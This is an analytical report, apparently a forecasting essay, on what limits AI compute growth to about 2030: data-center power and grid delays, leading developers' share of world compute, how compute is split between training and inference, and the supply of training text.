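The two corrections cancel out, but 50 GW now looks too low. EPRI started from 5 GW of US AI capacity in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that world AI capacity was about 30 GW in the last quarter of that year. If half of that was in the United States, as EPRI assumed, US capacity was already about 15 GW. Anthropic forecast in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

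Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* puts the power needs of AI data centers across the industry at 15 GW in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027, with the leading company using about 10 GW of the 2027 total. Dean was nearly right about the number of chips in 2025 but forecast only half as much power as Epoch AI later estimated. One reason is that Dean allows 1,000 watts for an H100 and everything around it, while Epoch AI allows 1,700. Newer chips also need more power than Dean expected. According to Epoch AI (2026), the plans for SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee imply about 840 watts per H100e before cooling, whereas Dean assumed 700 watts including cooling for chips made in 2026. If the world has as many chips in 2027 as Dean forecast, those chips will probably need well over 62 GW.

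Estimates of electricity consumption are much lower than these capacity figures. The research firm Gartner estimated that AI servers consumed 95 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 11 GW, according to Tom's Hardware. Capacity grew during the year, and servers rarely run at full power all the time, but a site's power supply has to cover its peak.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November. The site, which Anthropic uses, has about 1,037 MW of IT power (the power for computing equipment, without cooling), compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2 and 824 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values, so New Carlisle's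 lead over Colossus 2 is uncertain. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

The record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. The power record has grown only 2.3x a year, and the difference roughly matches the annual improvement in chip efficiency. The computing trend is based on ten record-setting data points. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a doubling time of nine months.

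Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100e, until the second half of 2027. Then a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The computing capacity of the largest site would grow about 2.2x a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2028, well below its recent rate. Epoch AI calls this a return to the trend, and 3.7 million is within the trend's wide margin of error, though below its central estimate.

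Planned sites are big enough for the largest runs until about 2028, when EPRI expects those runs to need 1–2 GW. In 2030, a 4 GW run would need about 1.5 times the power of the completed Fairwater site, including its cooling, and a 16 GW run would need about six times the site's power. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less, so a site started in 2027 or 2028 could still be ready for a 2030 run if the company can get the power.

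### What delays power

A data center needs a connection to the grid, and the grid needs enough power stations to meet peak demand. Both are running short in the United States. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) estimates that the country adds only about 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on at the peak. Companies are building far more solar power and batteries than that, but all solar plants stop at sunset, so each new one does less to meet the evening peak. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data about chips and data centers. They expect the US grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027, and forecast that the country will add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030.

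The shortage is clearest in PJM, the largest US grid, which runs from Chicago to New Jersey. At its auction for 2027–28, PJM secured capacity 14.4% above expected demand, about 6.5 GW short of its 20% target.

New power stations have to wait for permission to connect to the grid, and in 2024 Epoch AI put the average wait at five years. Even approved projects may not be built. In PJM, projects totaling about 57 GW have finished the grid operator's studies and received connection offers, but since 2020 developers there have canceled about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, mostly because they couldn't get permits, equipment or financing.

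Gas turbines, and the transformers that connect power stations to the grid, now take three to four years to deliver, up from about 18 months. A gas plant that once took two years to build therefore takes at least four. Norris (2025) told a congressional committee that transformer prices had risen 80% since 2020. New transmission lines typically take about ten years. Because of such delays, a utility may promise a data center 500 MW in 2027, then say that it can't deliver until 2029, often without paying any penalty.

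Local disputes can stop a project even if it has money and equipment. Two utilities challenged Amazon's nuclear contract in Pennsylvania, arguing that it let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs, and asked regulators to cap the purchase at 300 MW. xAI faced a legal challenge in 2025 for running more than 400 MW of gas turbines in Memphis without permits. Residents also oppose some projects, and builders compete for the same electricians and materials.

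Estimates of data center delays vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the data company SynMax analyzed satellite images and found that major projects due in 2026 would miss their dates by more than three months. The companies denied it. Goldman Sachs (2026) expected only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to arrive on time. Another widely quoted estimate was that only 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the United States in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis replied that its satellite data showed more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone.

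For a forecast, whether delays are getting longer matters more than how long they are. Suppose the industry plans to grow its capacity 2.5x a year. If every site is three months late, the industry has about 20% less capacity than planned at any time, but capacity still grows 2.5x a year. If the delay increases by three months each year, each planned year of growth takes 15 months, and actual growth falls to about 2.1x a year. *America's Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule* (Blunt 2026) reported in June that the gap between planned and actual dates had widened in recent months. Even so, Goldman Sachs expects power demand from US data centers to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027.

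### Ways around the grid

The most common way to avoid these delays is to generate power on site, which the industry calls "behind the meter." OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will power 1.4 GW of computing equipment with more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each and no grid connection. The engines total more than 2.1 GW, which leaves capacity for cooling and engine outages. Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 GW of its own generation. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest campuses proposed in 2025 were multi-gigawatt projects of this kind. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

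On-site generation became practical partly because AI companies accept more interruptions than other data center customers. The traditional standard of 99.999% uptime allows about five minutes of outage a year. On a grid, hundreds of power stations back each other up, but a campus that generates its own power has to buy spare engines to reach that standard. Many of Meta's AI data centers aim for only 99% uptime, or about three and a half days of outage a year, and have no backup generators. Smaller engines and fuel cells also let buyers avoid the wait for large turbines. The drawback is pollution. Astrid Atkinson, who used to work on reliability at Google, warned on the energy podcast Volts that this construction could lock in a lot of gas generation.

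Flexible demand relies on the grid's spare capacity outside peak hours. US power stations can produce about 1,200 GW, but they produced an average of 477 GW in 2023. A data center that agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power could connect without waiting for a new power station. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that such data centers could make the grid more stable.

The cost of covering grid shortages with batteries depends on how long each shortage lasts. If the grid is short for 22 hours a year and batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site needs about $100 million of batteries to keep running through shortages of an hour each. If all 22 hours come together, as they might in a winter storm, it needs $2.2 billion. Both sums are small next to the tens of billions the site costs. A developer could also pause a training run, which is easier than turning away customers.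 But the utility has to agree to connect the site on the condition that it stops drawing grid power during shortages, and the site still needs transformers and power lines.

Developers can also train one model at several sites, each with its own power supply. Each site processes part of every batch of training data and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. The sites combine their results before the next batch. Epoch AI calculated that two sites linked by a single network switch from 2024 would need about five seconds to exchange results for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit the largest run to about 3×10²⁸ FLOP. With the faster links that Epoch AI expects by 2030, an exchange would take less than a fifth of a second, and the connection would no longer be the main limit.

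Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model in more than one data center, and companies have already linked sites 15–50 miles apart. In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Training across sites helps when no single place has enough power, but it doesn't ease a national shortage because the sites together still need 10 GW.

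### Can developers pay their way past the limit?

The main argument that power won't limit AI scaling is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. When complete, Colossus 2 should have 1,531 MW of IT power and cost $58.0 billion, or $11.6 billion a year over five years. With cooling, it would use at most about 2.1 GW. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch AI gave for data centers in 2024, its electricity would cost at most $1.6 billion a year. If that price doubled, the site would cost about 12% more to own and run.

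Delays in getting power cost an AI developer much more than the power itself. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt, so a developer that gets its power a year earlier can afford to pay several times the normal price for it. Gas plants also aren't very expensive to build. At Epoch AI's 2024 figure of $900 per kilowatt, a plant for Colossus 2 would cost about $2 billion.

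This advantage will shrink, because chips are getting cheaper per operation faster than they are getting more energy-efficient, so a dollar's worth of chips needs more power over time. Epoch AI expected the cost of supplying that power, including new gas plants with carbon capture, to rise from about 20% of chip cost in 2024 to 40% in 2030. Even at 40%, a developer that expects to profit from its chips would probably pay for the power.

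Paying more doesn't always increase the total supply of power sooner. A developer that outbids a utility for a turbine due in 2028 gets that turbine, and the utility waits longer. AI companies as a group gain only by taking equipment or electricity from other users, and governments are unlikely to let them take very much. For total supply to grow quickly, higher prices have to bring in new sources. Gas engines and fuel cells suggest they can, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that getting around the turbine shortage proved far easier than many had feared. Levitt and Giuffre, of S&P Global, expect grid limits to raise the price of fast, independent power, but they expect data centers will still get power.

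However, some companies have had chips they couldn't use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, because it lacked finished buildings close to power. Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world, so money clearly hadn't solved the problem in time. In October 2026 it was still waiting for outside suppliers to deliver capacity. Gartner says that power now limits AI capacity, and Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons" when an interviewer asked what would do most to speed up the supply of compute.

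These cases show that power can limit one company for a year or so, but not that it limits the industry. If most buyers had nowhere to put new chips, they would order fewer, and memory makers couldn't have sold out of HBM for 2027 at much higher prices. SemiAnalysis also expects chip capacity to remain harder to add than data center capacity. Some companies may be buying chips early to keep their place in line, but few could afford to do that with most of their orders.

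Evidence from 2026 suggests that power mostly limits where and when companies can use their chips, while memory supply limits how many chips are made. That could change around 2028, when new memory factories start producing and the US grid has no spare capacity left. On-site generation would then have to supply more than 40 GW of new data centers a year, according to SemiAnalysis. If makers of engines and fuel cells can't expand that fast, power shortages will delay the use of chips across the industry.

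## How leading developers can outgrow world supply, and for how long

Anthropic's compute spending can grow 4x a year while the world's computing capacity grows 2.6x, because Anthropic uses only a small part of that capacity.

**Growth of a company's compute = growth of world compute × growth of the company's share**

If world compute grows 2.6x in a year and a company's share of it rises from 10% to 15.4%, the company's compute grows 4x without any chip maker having to speed up. A revenue-driven forecast for one developer and a supply forecast for the world can therefore both be right until the developer's share stops rising. Headroom is the part of world compute that leading developers don't yet use and could still acquire.

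### Who uses the world's AI compute

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five large US developers at the end of 2025. The last column shows each median divided by the 16 million H100e then in operation.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
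| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18%, in line with the 15–20% that Epoch AI had estimated in May, and all five used 38%. On the estimate of 12 million H100e, which assumes slower installation, OpenAI and Anthropic had 24%, and the five had about half. (Slower installation would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which start from the chips those companies bought.)

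The OpenAI figure has the best evidence because the company disclosed its power capacity. Epoch AI converts that capacity into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a separate estimate of 1.64 million H100e, calculated from OpenAI's cloud bill.

The Anthropic figure relies on OpenAI's estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do about a quarter less work per watt than the Nvidia and Google chips Anthropic also uses. The figure is consistent with what is known about individual sites. Amazon's Indiana campus held about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

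Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind depends on a guess about how Google divides its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. About half of its AI compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the running total, which is about 1.58 million H100e. The estimate for Meta also depends on a guess about allocation, since Meta's AI lab could plausibly have used anywhere from a third to four-fifths of the company's chips.

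Estimates of a developer's compute also depend on whether they include the chips a cloud company uses to run the developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI counts these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not for OpenAI, which did not pay for them. Including them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25%.

OpenAI's compute grew from about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, while world compute roughly tripled. OpenAI's share of the total rose from about 7% to 11% as a result. Anthropic grew even faster, from about 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million, and the two companies' combined share rose from about 11% to 18%.

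### How long the headroom lasts

If a company and the world each grow at a steady rate, the time until the company reaches its maximum share is

**Years = ln(maximum share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(company growth ÷ world growth)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of world compute and could get 80%, so that their share can grow fourfold. If their compute grows 4x a year and the world's grows 3x, their share grows 1.33x a year, and they reach 80% after ln(4) ÷ ln(1.33), or about 4.8 years. Epoch AI used these numbers in May as a deliberately simple illustration. With the more recent world growth rate of 2.6x, their share grows 1.54x a year and the headroom lasts only 3.2 years.

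| Maximum share | Developers 4x, world 3x | Developers 4x, world 2.6x | Developers 3x, world 2.6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 years | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 60% | 3.8 years | 2.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 80% | 4.8 years | 3.2 years | 9.7 years |

If leading developers grow 4x a year from the end of 2025 and can hold at most 80% of world supply, they would reach that limit between early 2029 and late 2030. Halving the limit to 40% makes those dates 1.6 to 2.4 years earlier.

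The growth rates matter more than the maximum share. If the two developers grow 3x a year instead of 4x, the headroom lasts about three times as long. If they keep growing 4x but world growth falls to 2x, their share goes from 20% to 80% in two years. Uncertainty about their present share matters less. If they grow 4x a year and the world grows 2.6x, starting from 24% instead of 15% shortens the headroom by about a year.

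The formula also requires growth rates for chips. Anthropic's 4x is growth in spending, and part of the increase in 2026 went to higher prices.

*AI 2027*'s compute forecast uses nearly the same ratio. Dean multiplies growth in world compute of 2.25x a year by growth in the leading company's share of about 1.5x a year, so that company's compute grows 3.4x a year. Its share rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. OpenAI's share did grow about 1.5x in 2025. Dean ends the forecast in 2027, before the leader's share gets high enough to limit its growth much. At 1.5x a year, a company with 20% would reach 80% in another 3.4 years, assuming no competitor grows at the same speed.

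The last increases in leading developers' share of world compute would be harder to achieve than steady growth rates suggest. The table follows two developers that together start with 20% of world compute and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 2.6x.

| Year | Their share of world compute | Their share of the year's new compute | Growth of everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 38% | 2.3x |
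| 2 | 47% | 58% | 2.0x |
| 3 | 73% | 89% | 1.3x |

In the third year, the two developers would have to take nearly nine of every ten new chips. By the end of the fourth, they would need more compute than the world has. Prices would probably slow them well before then, so the formula gives an upper limit on how long these growth rates could last.

### What the plans for 2027 imply

The most aggressive published forecast is close to this path for the first two years. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, made it in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He expects the world to add 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take about 30% of the new capacity in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027, and to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

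If newer chips do a third more work per watt each year, the two companies' share of newly installed capacity would have to rise again, from 45% to roughly 60%, for them to end 2028 with half of the world's compute, as claimed. If their share stayed at 45%, they would end the year with about 40% of the world's compute.

The developers' own plans point to a much smaller share. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. With the same allowance for better chips, its compute would grow about 4.8x in 2026, 2.5x in 2027 and 2.1x in 2028. Its share would rise sharply in 2026 and then stop rising, leaving most of the headroom unused.

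OpenAI expected to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI takes to mean about 12. Together the two companies would then add about 11 GW that year, or 22% of the 50 GW that Patel expects worldwide. Patel's figure is about twice as high.

Part of the gap may be a matter of definition, since Patel counts the chips Amazon uses to sell Anthropic's models, and company plans may not. Plans also tend to grow. *IPO前的军备竞赛* reports that in August OpenAI raised its expected compute spending through 2030 from $665 billion to about $750 billion. Anthropic told investors in December 2025 that it would spend $180 billion renting servers by 2029, and by September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion over about a decade. But Anthropic's firm commitments for the year to September 2027 imply spending growth of only about 1.8x, and OpenAI's revenue stalled after it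 raised its forecast. For 2027, 22% looks like a reasonable lower bound, and 40–50% would require the two companies to buy a lot of capacity beyond their public plans.

### What sets the maximum share

To help gauge how high the two companies' share could go, this table uses Epoch AI's estimates to show who had the 16 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| User | Compute (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
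| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | 18% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI | 3.2 million | 20% |
| Other internal uses at Google and Meta | 1.6 million | 10% |
| Chinese companies | 0.8 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 7.5 million | 47% |

The "everyone else" row is what remains after subtracting the others, so it includes all their errors. Epoch AI thinks it covers smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. If OpenAI and Anthropic took all of this compute, they would have about 65%. They could reach 80% only by also taking compute from their largest rivals or from the businesses that Google and Meta run on AI.

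Recommendation systems are the main example of such a business. Meta uses large models to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and analysts think this takes about half of its chips. Meta credits AI recommendations with a 30% increase in time spent watching videos on Instagram, and it earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising. It would give up those chips only for a very high price.

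According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. They may use more than they own, because they can rent chips abroad. Patel expects China to add capacity much faster from 2028, when its own factories could be making millions of AI chips a year. Those chips would count toward world supply, but American developers probably couldn't buy them, so the world total would overstate how much room those developers have to grow.

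Cloud customers often sign five-year contracts, which put much of the remaining compute out of leading developers' reach for now. But these contracts don't protect other users for long, because if world compute keeps growing 2.6x a year, the chips running at the end of 2025 will be 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. Contracts for chips that haven't been made yet matter more, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest buyers of those chips.

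Financing is unlikely to constrain leading developers soon. Investors committed $34.5 billion to the company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). They lent $4.5 billion of it without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Another $15.2 billion in loans is paying for 1.43 GW of data centers, and Google is covering part of the risk that the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying rent. Anthropic announced the program when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Broadcom and the investment firms want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 GW by 2028.

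The price of compute is a stronger limit. Patel says compute costs $10–15 million per megawatt per year, and anyone can download a public model, run it at that price and make a profit. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to outbid these users to take 70% of new capacity in 2028, which Patel thinks would cost them $25–50 million per megawatt. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it could afford the lower end of that range. But its ability to pay depends on selling better models than anyone else. If governments or its own safety rules kept its best models off the market, it would earn less from each chip and lose some of its bidding advantage.

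### Renting from rivals

A developer can also get compute from a competitor that has chips but earns less from them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center, and part of Colossus 2, from xAI's parent company, SpaceX. Colossus 1 holds about 280,000 H100e, so renting it added nearly a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 without requiring any new chips.

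SpaceX has since rented 110,000 chips to Google, a rival that owns more AI compute than any other company, for $920 million a month starting in October. It has also rented a smaller number to the startup Reflection AI for $150 million a month. The chips Google is renting amount to about 280,000 H100e, so it pays roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour, a premium over the open-market price of $2.74 in October.

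Most cloud companies sign customers before they build, because lenders want a signed contract. SpaceX had already built its data centers, so it could offer capacity immediately when Anthropic urgently needed it. Patel thinks Meta is in a similar position and can choose between using its chips and renting them out. If both companies rent out much of their capacity, OpenAI and Anthropic could go well beyond 65%.

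A developer can quickly lose compute it rents this way. At full delivery, Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month, but SpaceX could take back the capacity under one by early April 2027 and under the other by the end of May, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If SpaceX's own models improved, it might want the chips back before Anthropic's newer suppliers had financed the capacity to replace them.

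A maximum share of 40–60% for the two companies therefore seems more likely than 80%, unless several large rivals stop competing. If the two companies grow 4x a year and world supply grows 2.6x, they would reach 40% in the summer of 2027 and 60% in the summer of 2028. If they follow their published plans, they won't reach either share by those dates.

### When the headroom ends

Once the leading developers can't increase their share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. If it had been growing 4x a year, its growth would fall to about 2.6x a year even if the chip industry kept up its pace.

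Returning to 4x growth would require the whole industry to grow that fast. Epoch AI calculates that capex would have to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper per operation. Even if capex only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of what the world economy produces today. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to dramatically speed up economic growth.

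But it doesn't expect progress to stop. Even flat spending adds to the world's stock of chips. Suppose that world compute has been growing 2.5x a year, spending then stops rising, and each dollar buys 30% more compute every year. World compute would still grow about 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third. Developers can also keep improving their methods and train new models on the chips they already have.

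Rising chip prices would probably also make the slowdown gradual. As the leading developers buy a larger share of each year's chips, they bid up the price, and each extra dollar buys less. Their compute growth would start to slow while they could still increase their share.

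## From a company's computers to a single training run

A developer's total compute limits the size of its next training run, but runs usually stay far below that limit because most of the company's chips are used for other work.

### Where the compute goes

A developer uses its chips mainly to serve customers, run experiments, generate synthetic data, and do the final training run. In the experiments, researchers train many smaller models to find out which ideas work. Synthetic data is training text produced by AI models. The final training run produces the model that the company releases.

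Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference that year, so final runs took only about 7% of its total compute spending.

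Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP of each company's final training runs, then converted those estimates to dollars using likely ranges for utilization and the hourly price of a chip.

| Developer | Period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
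|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that the leaders have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. It falls to 12.2% without them, though that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

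These are shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, on failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

They are also shares of a full year's spending, whereas a forecast requires the fraction of chips that one run occupies while it lasts. If all of OpenAI's final training in 2024 had been a single 100-day run, it would have occupied about a quarter of the company's average number of chips. OpenAI did several runs, so the largest probably occupied less. Even a quarter is far below the 80% that Epoch AI assumed for 2030.

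### How a run can outgrow its company

**Growth of the largest run = growth of the company's compute × growth of the fraction used for the run × growth in run length**

OpenAI's largest training runs have recently grown more slowly than its total compute. The company used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Its stock of chips grew 4.5x in 2025. Epoch AI concluded that, because the company now had so many chips relative to the size of its runs, training compute would probably return to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long".

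Suppose a developer's compute grows 2.5x a year and the compute used for its largest training run grows 5x a year. The run starts at 10% of the developer's chips, and its length stays the same. Its share of the chips then has to double every year, to 20%, 40% and then 80%. The compute left for everything else grows by 2.2x in the first year and 1.9x in the second, but shrinks by 17% in the third, even though total compute is still growing 2.5x a year. The developer would have to turn away customers or cancel experiments to finish the run.

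In practice the limit probably comes earlier. Even a run that took all of OpenAI's research and training chips would use only about half of the company's compute, and researchers need some of those chips to prepare the run. Developers first do smaller trial runs to catch problems, and a bigger final run usually needs bigger trials.

Once the fraction stops rising, the largest run can grow only as fast as the company's computing capacity. In the example, the run's growth would drop from 5x to 2.5x a year even if chip supply and revenue kept growing at the same rates. A developer could postpone this slowdown for a while by making its runs longer.

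### The pull of customers

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend comparable amounts on training models and serving customers, because each can partly replace the other. A model with more training can give equally good answers with less computation per answer. Suppose that doubling the training budget halves the cost of serving customers at the same quality. If a developer that spends $10 billion on each cut either budget to $5 billion, it would have to raise the other to $20 billion, and its total spending would rise from $20 billion to $25 billion. The equal split is cheapest only if training and serving trade off at that rate and the developer can move chips freely between them.

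In a shortage, companies have a stronger incentive than this to use compute for customers instead of training. Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). If 40% of that compute served customers, as in 2025, each dollar of serving compute brought in about $4.30. Using $1 billion of chip time for a training run would then mean more than $4 billion in lost sales, as long as customers were waiting for the chips. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic has moved a larger share of its compute to customers since 2025.

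Whether customers will be waiting depends on how fast their demand grows compared with the capacity to meet it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4x a year, while rough measures of demand were growing about 10x.

For the supply side, the researchers calculated how fast Nvidia's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing speed at the end of 2025. The time a chip takes to process the user's input depends mostly on its computing speed, while the time it then takes to write the answer, one token at a time, depends mostly on its memory speed. The researchers calculated both times and used 111 benchmark runs to correct them for real-world losses.

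They found that the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, which is more typical of long coding sessions. Computing speed was growing 3.4x a year and memory bandwidth 4.1x, and in the long run the slower of the two limits growth.

For demand, they used the number of tokens Google processed and an estimate for all providers together, both of which had grown about tenfold in a year. They also calculated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as engineers at Meta and Apple reportedly do. That came to between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Nvidia chips could handle the high end only if requests were fairly short.

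The demand figures are weak evidence, as Epoch AI acknowledged. Nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models that processed those tokens. Google's count includes search summaries, which a small model can probably write. Providers also cut prices during the period, and more efficient models made new uses affordable.

Agents inflate the token count further because they send the same long history to the model again at each step. Chips can keep most of the earlier calculations in memory and reuse them. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test of agent workloads in which chips could reuse earlier calculations for more than 95% of the input. Tenfold growth in tokens may therefore need much less than tenfold growth in chips.

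Supply for this kind of work has also grown faster than the May estimate. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, whose index counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. If demand does grow 10x a year, supply falls behind by a factor of 2.9 a year at the May growth rate and 2.2 at Li's. Much of the 4.6x growth came from switching to newer chips, so that rate may not last.

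A shortage on that scale would make it expensive to set aside chips for a large run. It would also raise prices and revenue, and the revenue would pay for more chips a year or two later. The shortage would therefore hurt training most at first.

### Running out of text

A developer with enough chips for a larger run also needs enough data for it. The usual approximation is

**Training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens**

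If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formula counts only those. With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In a 2022 experiment called Chinchilla, the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta measured about 40, or roughly 16 trillion tokens in total. If the ratio stays constant, a run with four times the compute needs twice the text.

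In its forecast of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and that this will grow 50% by 2030. After allowing for quality, repeated use, and images, audio and video, it expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens to be available for training. That would be enough for runs of 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP.

Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If the largest runs grow 4x to 5x a year from there, they will reach the low end of that range in the second half of 2028 and the high end in 2033 or 2034. The forecast of 2×10²⁹ FLOP for 2030 falls inside the range, so data could limit a run of that size, but only if the stock of usable data is near the low end.

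#### Sparse models

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the data will run out sooner, because most frontier models may be sparse. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters to process each token. This saves compute, but experiments published in January 2025 found that sparse models need more text to make the best use of a given amount of compute. A model that uses one-eighth of its parameters for each token needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all its parameters. A model that uses one-thirty-second needs about six times as many.

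Nesov starts from Llama's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter and gets 120 and 240 for the two sparse designs. The table shows the formula's results for those ratios. The first two sizes are Nesov's projections for 2026 and for 2028–29, and the third is Epoch AI's projection for 2030.

| Size of the run | Dense model | One-eighth active | One-thirty-second active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10²⁷ FLOP | 160 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
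| 5×10²⁸ FLOP | 580 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2×10²⁹ FLOP | 1,150 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

For comparison, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of it of poor quality. By these numbers, the sparsest design would have run short of fresh text in 2026.

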